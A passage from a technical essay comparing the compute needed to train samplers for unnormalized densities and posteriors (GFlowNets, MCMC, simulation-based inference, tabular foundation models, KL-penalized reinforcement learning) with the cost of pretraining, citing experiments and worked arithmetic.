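| DIG-IN | 0.979 | 0.00075 | 0.014 |

MDNS and PDNS, two closely related samplers, each produced only one of the two modes, yet their effective sample sizes were slightly higher than DIG-IN's. Their error in log Z was the natural logarithm of 2, the value Xu's result predicts for a sampler that misses half of the probability. PDNS differs from DIG-IN only in lacking the Gibbs labels and damped updates, so one or both of these kept DIG-IN from collapsing to one mode.

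The compute needed for the labels depends on R. Flipping one Ising site affects only its four neighbours, so the code can work out all 625 single-site changes with about as much compute as one evaluation. If R were a program that could only score complete objects, the same labels would take 626 evaluations. DIG-IN generates 512 new grids every 100 steps, or 768,000 in a full run. Labelling them takes the equivalent of about 768,000 evaluations if the code can use the structure of R, and about 480 million if it can't.

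He, Blessing and colleagues also compared learning from a density with learning from samples. They described alanine dipeptide with 60 coordinates and the larger alanine tetrapeptide with 120, and divided each coordinate into 64 bins. They trained two identical networks for the same number of steps, one with DIG-IN and the other by maximum likelihood on frames from a long molecular simulation. DIG-IN had the higher effective sample size on both molecules, reaching about 50% on the smaller one. Its reweighted samples also matched the simulation's proportions of the main molecular shapes, so its higher effective sample size doesn't come from missing modes.

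A model fitted to samples is therefore not always better, even when the samples are good. But this comparison doesn't overturn the 2025 result, because it equalizes training steps, not evaluations. Each set of labels took 3,840 evaluations for the dipeptide and 7,680 for the tetrapeptide. The results also depended heavily on the choice of coordinates. When the researchers described the molecules by the vectors between bonded atoms, DIG-IN's effective sample size on the dipeptide fell to about 10%, and its result on the tetrapeptide was no longer good enough. The network fitted to samples did worse, with an effective sample size of less than 0.1% on both molecules.

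### When the network costs more than it saves

Counting only density evaluations leaves out the compute used for network training. *Generative Nested Sampling of Atomistic Thermodynamic Landscapes* (Coretti, Unglert and colleagues, 2026) reports hours as well as density evaluations. The target was a system of eight disks in a two-dimensional box, which has 16 coordinates. The disks attract each other at a distance and repel each other strongly when close.

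Nested sampling starts with a large set of random arrangements, here 10,000. Each iteration removes the arrangement with the highest energy and replaces it with a new random one with lower energy. The set gradually shifts toward low-energy arrangements, and the energies removed along the way can be used to calculate Z at any temperature. Most of the computation goes into finding independent replacements. The standard method uses MCMC, which here took about 100,000 evaluations per iteration for 500,000 iterations.

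The new version trains a normalizing flow on the current and recent sets, uses it to propose replacements, and accepts or rejects them according to their importance weights. The researchers could have trained the flow on the energy function too, but they used only samples. They judged that the energy shows which arrangements are allowed but gives only a weak signal about how probability is distributed among them.

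The flow had about 23 million parameters, and the researchers tried several training schedules. The table's last column is an estimate for an energy function that takes 1,000 times as long to compute, assuming the network's running time stays the same.

| Method | Evaluations | Measured hours | Estimated hours with a 1,000 times slower energy function |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC only | 50 billion | 12 | 12,000 |
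| Flow, longest training | 512 million | 33 | 156 |
| Flow, fastest run | 757 million | 8.5 | 190 |

The longest-trained flow cut the number of evaluations almost a hundredfold, but the run took nearly three times as long as MCMC. The fastest run saved somewhat fewer evaluations and took about 30% less time than MCMC.

Using the network saves time overall if an evaluation takes longer than the time spent training and running the network divided by the number of evaluations saved. By these figures, the longest training saves time when an evaluation takes more than about 2.4 microseconds, and the fastest run when it takes more than about 0.6. In the MCMC run, an evaluation took about 0.9 microseconds on average, with many running in parallel. The longest training is the best choice of the three only when evaluations are about 420 times slower than in this experiment. Many accurate models of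 materials are that slow or slower, which is why Coretti and colleagues expect larger gains in practice. They also caution that they optimized neither method thoroughly.

Before each retraining, the method runs 100 ordinary MCMC iterations to refresh the set, so that the flow doesn't train only on its own output. In the fastest run, these iterations used 444 million of the remaining 757 million evaluations but only about 1.3% of the time.

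Fitting was difficult at some stages even though samples were always available. The flow's proposals were accurate at high energies, where the disks are spread almost at random, and at low energies, where they form a crystal. At intermediate energies, where the disks resemble a dense liquid, the method had to reject far more proposals. The difficulty correlated much more closely with the number of distinct families of arrangements than with the overall spread of the arrangements. A target with many modes can therefore increase the compute needed for fitting as well as for search.

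### Small targets with known answers

All of these targets are small, with between 2 and 2,500 dimensions. The largest is an Ising grid on which He, Blessing and colleagues trained a single sampler for many temperatures and magnetic fields. The targets are all physical systems or artificial densities. None is a distribution over theories written in language, and no study here trains a sampler at the scale of a large language model. The finding that the gap quadruples each time the dimension doubles comes from one family of targets at one budget, and there is no good reason to extend it to text.

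The techniques that saved the most evaluations also rely on properties that a score for text may lack. Langevin preconditioning and Flow Sampling need a gradient. Gibbs labels don't, but they take little compute only if a change in one place has a simple, local effect on R. If R can score only complete passages, labelling one twenty-token passage takes about two million evaluations with the 100,278-token vocabulary mentioned earlier.

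The choice of test targets may also favour MCMC. On artificial mixtures, researchers can check for missed modes by drawing true samples directly. For molecules and lattices, the reference samples usually come from long MCMC runs or similar simulations. He, Blessing and colleagues, for instance, checked their peptides against parallel tempering and their lattices against a specialized MCMC method that flips whole clusters of sites. Targets on which every known MCMC method fails rarely become benchmarks, because nobody could check the results. The finding that MCMC followed by fitting uses the fewest evaluations therefore comes from a target on which MCMC works, and MCMC may not work on a posterior over theories.

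## Ways to obtain samples after all

The samplers in those experiments started with only a formula for R. When the target is a posterior, R is a prior times a likelihood, and a computer can often sample from both by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then generating data from that hypothesis. The hypothesis is an exact sample from the posterior given the generated data, but this method doesn't let us choose the dataset.

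### Choosing the answer before the data

If a program draws h from P(h) and then draws D from P(D | h), the pair comes up with probability

P(h) × P(D | h) = P(D) × P(h | D)

The left side follows the order in which the program generated each pair. The right side describes the same pairs as if the program had first drawn a dataset and then a hypothesis from its posterior. So the hypotheses paired with a given dataset D are exact draws from P(h | D), even though nobody has computed that posterior.

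The four theories from the first section each had a prior of 1/4, and the probabilities of the data under them were 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. In 1,000 simulations, each theory comes up about 250 times and produces the same data about 25, 25, 50 and 100 times, respectively. These roughly 200 cases split in the proportions 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which is the posterior. The other 800 or so simulations produce different data and provide samples from other posteriors.

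A network can now learn to predict h from D by maximum likelihood. Its average loss is

−Σ P(h, D) log q(h | D) = Σ P(D) [H(D) + KL(P(·|D)‖q(·|D))]

The right-hand sum runs over datasets. The network can't change H(D), the entropy of the posterior for D, so training reduces the forward KL averaged over datasets. Training needs neither R nor Z. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) stress in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* that this works only if the datasets come from the assumed prior and likelihood.

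Scientists call the method neural posterior estimation. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a simulated ball throw. The hypothesis is the angle of the throw, the data are the distance, and wind and measurement error add noise. A distance of 13 metres can result from a low throw or a high one, but not from one in between, so the posterior has two modes. Simulated throws of both kinds land at 13 metres, so a network trained on 1,000 throws learns both modes without any search.

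A posterior can be hard to learn even from exact samples. A program can pick two large primes and multiply them, which gives an exact sample from the posterior over the factors given the product. It can generate billions of these examples with little compute, but nobody knows how to train a network on them to factor large numbers.

### Networks trained on a prior over datasets

Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) predict new data directly, without first inferring a hypothesis. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version in which the training code draws a hypothesis, generates a table of examples from it, and hides some of the labels. A transformer then predicts the hidden labels from the rest of the table. By the same algebra as before, this training minimizes forward KL to the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average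 of all hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

Müller and colleagues first tested this on Gaussian processes, a standard family of random curves whose predictive distribution has an exact formula. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On a more general prior with no such formula, the network approximated the predictive distribution better than NUTS, a gradient-based MCMC method, and ran 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast, not counting its training. For several common statistical models, *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) also reports posterior samples about as good as those from MCMC.

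The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which predicts missing labels in tables such as medical records. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025) reports that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) extends the approach to a million rows, and TabPFN models ranked first on all seven benchmarks in the company's overview.

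The training takes little compute compared with training language models. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) trained a comparable network on about 35 million synthetic datasets in 24.5 GPU-days on H100s. Its predecessor used about 83 million datasets and 60 GPU-days on older A100s, each equivalent to roughly half an H100. *TabOmics* (2026), a smaller model for biological measurements, took 2.1 A100 GPU-days. All these networks learn from questions with known answers, as in pretraining, and new questions can be generated without limit. But somebody has to design the prior, and Qu and colleagues' network performed substantially worse when they trained it with the predecessor's prior.

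### When the real data look like none of the simulations

The average loss weights each dataset by P(D), its probability under the simulator. Training therefore hardly constrains the network's answer for a dataset that the simulator almost never produces, just as pretraining hardly constrains a language model's predictions on text unlike anything in its corpus.

Deistler and colleagues warn that if a gust carries the ball further than any simulated throw, the network can behave erratically and return a spurious posterior, rather than a very uncertain one or the one for the longest simulated throw. MCMC uses the actual data in every evaluation of R, so it still targets the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model is wrong. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that an amortized network can drift away from that posterior, and that its answer may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian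 update. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a rare Category 5 storm, for which a network might confidently underestimate the peak surge.

Even a correct simulator doesn't solve the problem if it produces the observed dataset too rarely. For example, the target with one hidden 20-bit string s can be read as a posterior. Every string has the same prior probability, and the observed data are about a million times as probable under s as under any other string. If the data are certain under s, a simulation produces them about once in 524,000 attempts, so simulating until they appear takes no less compute than searching for s. Simulation saves compute only if the network can learn from other datasets, each with its own hidden string, how to infer the string from the data.

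In one test, Mittal and colleagues assumed a nonlinear regression model, but the real data came from a Gaussian process. A network trained with forward KL on data simulated from the assumed model had a prediction error of 8.56, against 0.12 for one trained with reverse KL on the same simulated data. The mismatch between model and data probably doesn't cause most of that difference, because forward KL also did far worse on nonlinear regression when the assumed model was correct. The effect of the mismatch is clearer between two reverse-KL networks, where training on data from the Gaussian process instead of simulated data reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.055.

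Reverse KL can use real data because, unlike forward KL, it doesn't need the true hypothesis behind each dataset. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) adds real data to simulation-based training by penalizing variation across hypotheses in P(h) × P(D | h) / q(h | D). As in trajectory balance, this ratio is the same for every h if the network is perfect. Both methods again require density evaluations and risk missing hypotheses that the network never proposes.

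Another remedy is to change the prior until the simulations resemble real data. Earlier networks of this kind did well on clean tables but fell behind conventional models on harder ones, for example when the test cases came from a hospital absent from the training data. Prior Labs therefore adjusted its synthetic data to include more realistic groups and wider tables. TabPFN-3.5 now leads overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark of these harder tables, though conventional neural networks tuned for each dataset still lead on its grouped, temporal and large tables. *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026) reports that a well-tuned tree-based method, trained from scratch on each table, ranked above the previous version, TabPFN-3.

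However, a broader prior means that more simulations produce data unlike anything anyone will observe, and any change to the prior requires retraining, as *GenSBI* (2026) notes. Sequential methods use fewer simulations by concentrating them on hypotheses that already seem plausible for one observed dataset, but they have to find those hypotheses first, and the network no longer works equally well for every dataset.

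### Searching first and fitting afterwards

A researcher can also run MCMC on the real dataset, rather than simulate new ones, and fit a network to the resulting samples. On the 40-mode mixture, this took far fewer density evaluations than training a sampler directly. The fitting stage is ordinary maximum likelihood, but the evaluations used by MCMC still count toward the compute budget. If fitting requires N independent samples and MCMC needs k evaluations for each, the budget includes N × k evaluations before the network starts training.

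A network fitted to MCMC samples also reproduces their errors. If the MCMC walks miss a mode, a network with zero forward KL to their output misses it too, and held-out samples from the same walks won't show that it is missing. If there is only one posterior to sample from, the MCMC samples may be enough without a network.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute this route takes for text. The target is a language model's distribution over responses, restricted to the set S of responses that show some rare behaviour, such as swearing in answer to an innocent question. The unnormalized density is the model's probability p(y) if y is in S and zero otherwise, so Z is p(S), the probability that the model shows the behaviour.

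Here the search needs no MCMC, because the researchers can sample ordinary responses and keep those that show the behaviour. The kept responses are exact draws from the target. Each takes 1/p(S) attempts on average, where p(S) is the probability that a response shows the behaviour, so a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses takes 100,000 attempts. To have reliable references, the researchers sampled a billion responses from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 50 million for each of 20 prompts. They then compared samplers on 21 tasks, with p(S) between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹.

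The baseline fine-tunes the model on the samples it keeps. Several other methods, including a GFlowNet method, instead draw from the sampler during training. None was more efficient than the baseline, although in principle they should need less compute, because the sampler shows the behaviour more often as it improves. They often failed on the rarest behaviours, where they found few examples to learn from. At the largest budget, the GFlowNet method reached a slightly lower reverse KL, but the difference was within the margin of error.

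Methods that take fewer model calls stopped improving early. Choosing a system prompt that encourages the behaviour gave no further improvement after about 100,000 calls, while fine-tuning on exact samples caught up after about a million and continued to improve. In one task, the model is asked what "get sandbagged" means and swears in about 1 in 18,000 answers. Fine-tuning reached a forward KL of 3.1 and a reverse KL of 4.3 after 3.7 million calls, enough for about 200 exact samples. With a chosen prompt, both were about 25 after 19,000 calls.

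Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is both efficient and faithful. Their targets are hard in that a response that nearly shows the behaviour still scores zero. A posterior that gives partial credit to near misses could favour methods that learn during the search. But these responses had at most 50 tokens, and every method did worse on two other behaviours that allowed up to 2,048 tokens.

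### Starting from a pretrained model

The search in *PosteriorBench* was possible at all because it began with a model that already wrote sensible answers. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, had used the same advantage to train samplers for hidden text. Given the beginning X and the end Y of a story, for example, the task is to sample the missing middle Z. A language model can compute the probability of the whole text for any proposed middle, so

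R(Z) = p_LM(XZY)

is easy to evaluate. Sampling Z is hard because the model writes from left to right and doesn't take the ending into account. A chain of reasoning between a question and its answer has the same form.

Hu and colleagues copied the pretrained model and fine-tuned the copy as a GFlowNet, using a loss that is related to trajectory balance and computed on partial passages. The original model computed R. The candidates came from the copy's own draws, draws at other temperatures, and a replay buffer. In a simple test, they prompted a model with 6 billion parameters for random integers between 0 and 100. GFlowNet fine-tuning reduced the model's reverse KL to the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Fine-tuning with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that maximizes reward, taught the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution very uneven.

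The main experiments measured performance on tasks:

| Task | GFlowNet | Supervised fine-tuning | Other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing story sentence, similarity to the original | 0.184 | 0.094 | 0.081 (prompting) |
| Opinion or fact in film reviews, 10 labelled examples | 71.4% | 64.3% | 61.3% (examples in the prompt) |
| The same, 50 labelled examples | 87.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% (examples in the prompt) |
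| Arithmetic with 3 numbers | 95.2% | 72.1% | 30.6% (PPO) |
| Arithmetic with 4 numbers | 75.4% | 19.6% | 13.7% (PPO) |
| Arithmetic with 5 numbers | 40.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% (PPO) |

In the arithmetic task, the model could use a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the steps. The training problems had only three or four numbers. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning was large on this task, but on the film reviews it disappeared with 50 labelled examples.

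These results don't show how closely the samplers matched their posteriors, because a sampler can give the right answer while leaving out most valid chains of reasoning. The researchers also helped the arithmetic sampler search by putting 50 worked solutions in its replay buffer before training. Hu and colleagues list further limits in their slides for a 2024 conference: training is slower than supervised fine-tuning, each sampler serves one task, exploration remains difficult, and the method assumes that the base model is a good model of the world.

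Later work has mostly applied the method to new tasks. *FlowRL* (2025) uses it for competition mathematics. *GFlowPO* (2026) uses it to search for better prompts and lists other applications, including puzzles, faster distributed training, and finding varied prompts that make a model misbehave. *GFlowRL* (2026) is an attempt to scale the method up for reasoning, and it keeps probability on several good lines of reasoning instead of concentrating it on one. The GFlowNet test in *PosteriorBench* is a stricter check because it compares the sampler's distribution with exact samples. The test's pass-or-fail scores are also less informative than those in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where even a poor story middle has some probability that training can improve on.

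### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

A common form of reinforcement learning for language models also trains on an unnormalized density. Developers start from a pretrained model, p_ref, and train a copy q to earn a high reward r(x) without moving too far from the original. The objective to maximize is

Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖p_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Now let R(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β), let Z be its sum, and let p* = R/Z. Writing out the KL and collecting the terms turns the objective into

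β log Z − β KL(q‖p*)

Since log Z doesn't depend on q, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from q to p*. The pretrained model acts as a prior and exp(r/β) as a likelihood.

Suppose the pretrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. A correct answer's weight then grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and correct answers get 96% of the probability in p*. Their relative proportions stay the same as in the pretrained model. If β is zero, any distribution over correct answers gets the full reward, including one that always produces the same answer.

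The example also shows that pretraining has already done much of the search. With a pretrained model, the trainer needs about 1,000 attempts to find a correct answer. A sampler that started with random tokens would almost never write a sentence, let alone a correct answer.

The pretrained model helps only where it already gives non-negligible probability to the outputs the sampler needs. If it solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, training with a pass-or-fail reward will almost never find a success to learn from, however large exp(r/β) is. Success in reinforcement learning is also weak evidence of accurate sampling, because developers usually measure success by reward, and a model can earn a high reward by sampling from only a small part of p*.

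### Which route is open for theories about all human text

Simulation would require drawing theories from a prior and generating a corpus from each. Müller and colleagues mention random computer programs as a possible prior, which would make drawing theories easy, but short random programs don't produce anything like human libraries. Even a theory that gave each token a probability of one half would reproduce a given corpus of 15 trillion tokens with a probability of only 2^(−15 trillion). The network would therefore have to generalize from simulated worlds to a real one that none of them resembles. It would also have to take the whole corpus as input, while TabPFN-3.5 accepts at most a million rows. Simulation is more realistic for small parts of the problem, such as a medical question with a well-understood model of how the disease produces symptoms.

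MCMC would have to recompute the likelihood for every proposed change to a theory, and that likelihood could depend on the whole corpus. No MCMC method is known to move reliably between very different theories of the world, so there would be no trustworthy samples to fit a model to.

A pretrained model is the only one of these starting points that already exists at the right scale. But if developers use it as the prior, as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, that prior gives more weight to explanations people write more often, including popular wrong ones. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the pretraining corpus would also count the same evidence twice.

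Developers could instead define R by a separate prior and likelihood, and use the pretrained model only to initialize the sampler and suggest candidates. The target then doesn't depend on the pretrained model, and the sampler can learn from the model's suggestions through an off-policy loss such as trajectory balance. The search would start with theories that people have written down or come close to, and the model would help least with theories that nobody has thought of. This approach is generally available, but the Scientist AI design prohibits starting from a pretrained model.

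## Comparing the two compute budgets

Each budget is the compute used per item multiplied by the number of items. For pretraining, the items are tokens of text, and developers know how many they have. For a sampler, the items are candidates, and usually nobody knows in advance how many it will need.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Nearly all of a transformer's parameters are entries in matrices, and the network multiplies the numbers that represent each token by these matrices. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, derives the 6 from these multiplications. For one parameter and one token, they amount to the following:

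- To make a prediction, the network multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two operations.
- To find out how the loss depends on the parameter, the training code does another multiplication and addition.
- To find out how the loss depends on the input, it does one more of each. Earlier layers need this result for their own gradients.

Running a model therefore takes 2N operations per token, and training it takes 6N. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the number of tokens Meta used for Llama 3, would take 9 × 10²³ operations.

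The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which take more compute per token as passages get longer. How To Scale Your Model puts this extra compute at T/(8d) of the rule's estimate, where T is the length of the passage in tokens and d is the width of the network. With a width of 8,192, attention adds about 6% for passages of 4,096 tokens and doubles the total at about 65,000 tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N counts only the parameters that the token uses.

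### The sampler's budget

A sampler spends 2N operations per token to generate a candidate and 6N to learn from it. It also has to evaluate R. If it trains once on each of K candidates of T tokens, and one density evaluation takes E operations, the total is

K × (8NT + E)

Replaying a stored candidate adds another 6NT, but no generation and usually no new evaluation.

K includes every candidate the sampler needed to find the modes. Jain and colleagues describe GFlowNet training as a replacement for the computationally intensive search that MCMC would do, so the search belongs in the training budget. In the 20-bit example, E is tiny, but K is still about half a million.

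Suppose R can be computed with one forward pass through an equally large model. Then E is 2NT, and a candidate takes 10N operations per token, about 1.7 times the 6N for a token of text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same count for reinforcement learning, with 2N to generate, 2N for a forward pass through a frozen reference model, and 6N to update the network. Without the reference model, its count is 8N.

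The sampler's budget is 1.7 times the pretraining budget only if the sampler needs no more candidate tokens than pretraining needs tokens of text. If only one candidate in 100 is worth learning from, and the training code discards the rest after scoring them, each useful candidate takes 100 × 4N + 6N = 406N operations per token, which is 68 times the pretraining figure.

### A theory and a million records

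In the second illustration, each candidate is a theory of 1,000 tokens, and the data are a million records of 100 tokens each. A model as large as the sampler computes the likelihood by assigning a probability to every record given the theory.

| Step for one theory | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the theory | 1,000 | 2,000N |
| Read it before scoring | 1,000 | 2,000N |
| Score all the records | 100 million | 200,000,000N |
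| Learn from the theory | 1,000 | 6,000N |

If someone supplied the theory as a training example, only the compute in the last row would remain. Scoring the records takes about 33,000 times as much if the model processes the theory once and keeps the intermediate results, or about 370,000 times as much if it reprocesses the theory for each record.

For a model with N parameters, scoring takes 2N operations per token and pretraining takes 6N. Scoring three theories against a dataset therefore takes as much compute as one pass of pretraining a model of the same size on it, however large the dataset is. A sampler would need to score more than three theories to learn a posterior.

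The problem comes from using a large model to compute the likelihood. If the theory were a short formula that took 1,000 operations per record, scoring a million records would take a billion operations. That is about 1/60,000 of the compute a sampler with 10 billion parameters needs to learn from the theory. Many theories in physics are short formulas like this, but theories written in ordinary language usually aren't.

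### Scoring a random part of the data

One way to reduce the compute is to score each theory on a random selection of records. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) does this for a GFlowNet that learns which variables in a system influence which others. With m records chosen from n, the estimated score of a theory h is

log R̂(h) = log P(h) + (n/m) × (sum of log P(record | h) over the m chosen records)

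With 1,000 records out of a million, scoring takes 200,000N operations, or about 33 times the compute needed to learn from the theory.

To see what happens to the gradient, suppose a theory gives the two records in a dataset probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. If we ignore the prior, the base-2 logarithm of R is −1 − 3 = −4. If we score one record at random and double the result, we get −2 or −6, which average to −4.

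Suppose that log Z + log q is −3 for this theory. The true trajectory balance residual is −3 + 4 = 1. The estimated residual is −1 or 3, which also averages to 1. Since the gradient is twice the residual times ∇log q, its average is correct. The average squared loss is 5 instead of 1, but the extra 4 is the variance of the estimated score, which doesn't depend on the sampler's parameters.

Half of the individual updates still go in the wrong direction, and the noise is far worse with realistic datasets. If log P(record | h) has a standard deviation of 1 between records, the score estimated from m of n records has a standard deviation of about n/√m. For 1,000 records out of a million, that is about 32,000 nats. Scoring a batch of theories on the same records and estimating log Z from the batch removes the noise that all the theories share. But if the difference between two theories' log-probabilities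 still has a standard deviation of 0.1 per record, the noise in their comparison is about 3,200 nats.

That is accurate enough to reject a theory that is worse by tens of thousands, but too noisy to choose between theories whose scores differ by 1, where one is e times as probable as the other. Reducing the noise to 1 would require averaging about 10 million independent selections, or 10 billion scored records, while the whole dataset has only a million. A network also averages over many updates and related theories, which may help, but the factor of 33 applies to a single update, and the saving over a whole training run could be much smaller.

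The method also requires log P(data | h) to be a sum with one term per record. *Generative Flow Networks* points out that this fails when a hypothesis leaves its parameters unspecified. For example, if the hypothesis is that a coin is biased to some unknown degree, each toss is evidence about the bias and changes the probability of the next toss, so the tosses can't be scored separately. The sampler therefore has to propose a specific bias along with the hypothesis.

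Importance weights are wrong even on average, because they use R and not its logarithm. In the two-record example, the estimate of R is either 1/4 or 1/64, which averages 0.133, but the true value is 1/16, or 0.0625. A second theory that gives both records a probability of 1/4 has the same true R, and its estimate is always exact. Reweighting would therefore favour the first theory by about 2 to 1, although the two are equally probable.

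If the noise in log R̂ is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average weight is too high by a factor of e^(s²/2), which is about 90 when s is 3. The effective sample size becomes unreliable for the same reason, and so does the Metropolis rule, which compares R for two candidates. Fawkes and Hartford's forward-KL loss is also biased because it contains an importance weight. The gradient of the squared loss remains unbiased because it is linear in log R.

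### Operations and hours

Two programs with the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time on the same chips. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a program's work, its total number of operations, from its depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Generation has far more depth than training on the same number of tokens, because the network generates tokens one at a time but can process a known passage all at once.

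Generation also makes poor use of each chip. To produce one token for one candidate, the chip reads every parameter from memory, typically two bytes each, and performs two operations per parameter. That is one operation per byte, while an Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating many candidates at once helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But the chip must also read a separate stored record of each candidate's earlier tokens. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains that generation speed therefore levels off as the number of candidates grows, and that the chip may run out of memory before then.

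In measurements from reinforcement learning, generation took a much larger share of a training step's time than of its operations. By operation count, generation is only 2N out of 10N, or 20%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which it took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the step's time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports nearly 70%.

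We can use these figures to convert the ratio of 1.7 into time. If generation takes 70% of a step, scoring and learning take the other 30%. Learning accounts for 6N of their 8N operations, so it takes three quarters of that time, or 22.5% of the step. The whole step therefore takes 4.4 times as long as learning alone, or 8.9 times as long if generation takes 85%. This assumes that scoring, learning and pretraining all run at the same speed per operation.

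Long answers are a large part of the problem. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which trained reasoning models for Cantonese, the larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time. Generation took 81% of each step's time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. In an earlier training stage, generation took only 23% of the larger model's time, and updating the network took 41%.

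Better software can recover some of the lost efficiency. In speculative decoding, a faster method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together, without changing the output distribution. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this made whole training steps 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast. Besta and colleagues add that generation need not be the bottleneck for the whole system, because other chips can score finished candidates while longer ones are still being generated.

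Samplers trained with trajectory balance should suit such overlapping, because they can learn from candidates that an older version of the network generated. The measured times come from particular systems in 2025 and 2026, so the factor of 4.4 will probably shrink.

### Compute in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the only form of training on self-generated text that developers have run at very large scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The paper also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

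Smaller projects show how little such a percentage means by itself. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages.

| Model | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 | Pretraining, about 2.7 million | 0.04 |
| Indic model | 763 | Main phase of continued pretraining, about 25,000 | 0.03 |
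| CantoneseLLM v2 | 1,697 | Continued pretraining and fine-tuning, 327 | 5.2 |

The last two projects started from existing models, and their figures leave out the original pretraining. The ratios depend on how much reinforcement learning each developer chose to do, so they don't show how much is needed to reach a given accuracy.

Khatri and colleagues studied that question in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They found that the share of mathematics problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases:

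R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain is reached, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve, fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, closely predicted the second half.

The methods differed in their ceilings as well as in how fast they approached them. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the network compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curves, the less precise version would not have passed 0.52 with any amount of compute. Pretraining doesn't have this source of error, because it trains on text that people wrote.

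The number of candidates matters most when successes are rare. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a compute budget among problems per batch, attempts per problem and network updates. On hard problems, which the starting model solved in at most one of 16 attempts on average, more attempts per problem mainly helped find rare correct answers. The best number of attempts grew with the budget and then levelled off. In one series of runs, 2,048 attempts per problem gave no improvement over 512.

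All of these runs began with a pretrained model, so their budgets leave out the search that pretraining had already made unnecessary. Shen and colleagues counted the compute for both stages. They used chess, where they could train many small models, first on human games and then with reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Starting reinforcement learning early from a weak model gave poor results.

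These studies provide good evidence about the compute needed for generating, scoring and learning, but much less evidence about the compute needed to sample accurately from a distribution. Khatri and colleagues' starting method had no KL penalty, and Cheng and colleagues removed the penalty on hard problems to make training more stable. Without a penalty, the objective does not reward covering more than one correct answer.

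### What the budgets leave out

The 6ND rule does not include the work of producing the training text. The corpus in the chess experiments had 54 billion tokens, or about 13.5 billion moves at four tokens per move. If the players spent five seconds on each move, the moves took more than 2,000 years of human thought.

An estimate of what a developer has to spend can reasonably leave out the work of producing the games, since they already exist. But that work should be counted when estimating how much compute it takes to learn a distribution that nobody has sampled. Anyone who claims that a sampler needs about as much compute as pretraining is comparing a sampler budget that includes the search for good examples with a pretraining budget that leaves it out.

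The sampler has the advantage of an unlimited supply of examples. A model pretrained on a finite corpus also fits some of the corpus's chance features, as the four-string model did with its sixteen draws. An exact R has no such features, and it scores every new candidate correctly.

New candidates do become less useful, though. Cheng and colleagues attribute the levelling off in their experiments to the fixed set of problems and the fixed starting model, since the model eventually learns little from more attempts at the same problems. A sampler for a single posterior also learns little from new candidates if most of them resemble ones it has already scored.

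### Equal compute and unequal error

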